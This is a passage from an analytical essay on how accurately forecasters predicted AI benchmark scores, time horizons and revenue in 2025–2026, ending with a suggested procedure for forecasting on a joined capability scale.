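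Forecasters were too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified. Some expected scores to get close to the maximum, arguing that benchmark scores rise quickly once they reach the steep part of the curve. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reports a similar error in AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. The scenario predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. The record passed 90% in April 2026, so these forecasts were early by months rather than years.

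Very low starting scores don't always lead people to underestimate progress. "Humanity's Last Exam" suggested that models might pass 50% on its benchmark by the end of 2025, which was about two months too optimistic.

Forecasters underestimated the Cybench score by 20 points, partly because some expected companies to withhold results that would reveal strong hacking skills. OSWorld's score is hard to compare with the forecast because its makers changed most of the tasks in July 2025.

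On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems where a score of 1 represents a strong human solution, the median forecast was 1.1 and the actual result was 1.13. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) had called this forecast bullish because it required models to close most of the gap to the best human performance within a year. The result covers only five of the seven problems.

Many forecasters also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. About 86% of the ranges contained the result for RE-Bench, SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld, compared with 76.5% for FrontierMath and 70% for Cybench. As a group, the forecasters judged their uncertainty about scores fairly well. They did much worse on revenue, where only 58% of the ranges contained the result. Their median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion,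 and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

### Small tests and faulty tests

AI scores on a small, hard test can exceed a forecast almost immediately. In late 2025, the median expert on a Forecasting Research Institute panel expected the record on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

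The experts seem to have been wrong by five years, but a reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. The best earlier models had solved one each, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The 95% confidence interval for five out of 15 runs from about 12% to 62%, so the model's true success rate could have been below the forecast for 2026. However, the experts had been asked to forecast the record, and a lucky result still counts as a record.

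Correcting a benchmark's answer key can greatly change how accurate a forecast looks. In an undated copy of Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, traders gave a 4% chance to a score of 90% or more by the end of 2026, and their median forecast was about 64%. GPT-6 Astra then scored 97.6% in September on the corrected version of the test. If it had solved the same share of the sound problems in the old version and none of the faulty ones, it would have scored about 59%, and the traders would have been slightly too optimistic.

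### Trends on joined scales

Joined scales are less affected by a single faulty or unusual test. Ho and colleagues compared how well different scores predict METR's time horizons by fitting a line to about 60% of the models and predicting the rest. Their joined scale explained 85% of the variation, compared with 75% for GPQA Diamond and a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data.

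FrontierMath explained 97% of the variation in time horizons, but only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a time horizon, and a close fit is easy to get with so few. SWE-bench Verified predicted time horizons less accurately than guessing the average for every model. This comparison used models from the same period, so it isn't evidence that the joined scale predicts the future.

Ho and colleagues tested that by drawing a straight line through the record scores up to the start of September 2024 and extending it by a year. The line slightly underestimated the scores that followed. They had deliberately picked an unfavourable date, just before reasoning models appeared, and every later record holder in their data was a reasoning model.

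The underestimate may have been larger than "slightly" suggests. On their scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a capability of 1.81 in June 2024 and GPT-5 had 2.65 in August 2025, a gain of 0.84. At the rate they give for before April 2024, the gain would have been only about 0.4. A forecaster at the time would also have had to build the scale without the tests and scores that came later.

The projection from late 2025 was for a rise of 0.55 units a year, or about 13 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Starting from GPT-5's score of 150, that rate gives about 165 for mid-September 2026, very close to the 166 that GPT-6 Astra scored then. Two months later the projection was too low. It gives 167 for mid-November, with a range of 164 to 171 from the uncertainty in the rate, and GPT-6.2 Astra's reported score was 174.

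Cotra used the index in the same way in January 2026. The record was 154 and had been rising by 15.5 points a year, so she forecast 169 for the end of the year. If the later figure of 174 is right, the gain she forecast for the whole year was about three-quarters of the gain so far. The table's forecasts for single tests ranged from 13% of the actual gain on MATH to over 150% on FrontierMath after o3. The index looks like the safer basis for a forecast, but this compares one index forecast with eight single-test forecasts, and the one for OSWorld did equally well.

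Cotra also converted her index forecast into a score of about 85% on FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3, then lowered it to 80% because progress usually slows as scores near the maximum. The record was already 87% in June, although corrections to the test contributed to that score.

Time horizons have been harder to forecast, because small differences in the growth rate compound quickly. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. That would grow to somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026 at the long-run rate of slightly less than two doublings a year, or to about 40 hours at METR's estimate of the rate since 2023, a doubling every 131 days. Cotra forecast 24 hours, but wrote only weeks later that she now expected more than 100, if anyone could still measure it. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that two of its forecasters also shortened their estimates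 of the doubling time, from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months.

Experts asked about the 80% time horizon were more cautious than the trend. When their survey opened on April 20, 2026, the horizon was 1.5 hours, and their median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours. On May 8, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The experts didn't expect a horizon of eight hours until 2030. If the horizon kept doubling every 131 days from 1.5 hours, it would reach eight hours in early March 2027.

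A good forecast for a broad index can still be wrong about particular kinds of work. In January, Cotra also predicted what models would be able to do by the end of 2026. In August, she judged that progress in mathematics was well ahead of her predictions, while logistics and video were roughly on track (*Hurtling through 2026*, Planned Obsolescence, 2026). Several AI systems had achieved perfect scores at the Mathematical Olympiad, but none was close to organizing a wedding for 100 guests.

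### A procedure for forecasting

The following steps would avoid many of these errors.

1. Choose tests on which the best models score roughly 20% to 80%. Check how many questions each test has and how many of its official answers are wrong. Before forecasting, settle which version of the test counts and who will run it. The 24% for o3 that anchored many FrontierMath forecasts was OpenAI's own figure, and Epoch AI's highest measurement for the model was 18.7%.
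2. Join these tests to older ones through models that have taken both. Where there is a choice, include tests with gentle slopes, since Epoch AI notes that they can distinguish models over a wider range.
3. Extend the trend on the joined scale, using at least two plausible rates, and convert the results back into scores on each test.
4. Report past and expected gains in percentage points, in log-odds and on the joined scale. A claim that progress has sped up is much stronger if it holds in all three.
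5. Leave some tests and the latest year of results out of the calculation, then try to predict them. Compare the errors with those of two simple forecasts, one that assumes no change and one that extends each test's own trend.

Suppose the best model has an index value of 174 and scores 35% on a test with a slope of 0.1. If the index rises by 14 points in a year, the test's log-odds rise by 1.4 and the score reaches 69%. If the index rises by 19 points, the score reaches 78%. But if the test's slope is 0.2, even a 14-point rise takes the score to 90%. An error in the slope can therefore change the forecast more than an error in the pace of progress, and the slope is very hard to estimate while scores are near zero.

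Some of the tests left out in the last step should come from outside mathematics and programming. If the joined scale predicts the mathematics tests well but overestimates scores on office work, the forecaster needs a separate trend for office work.
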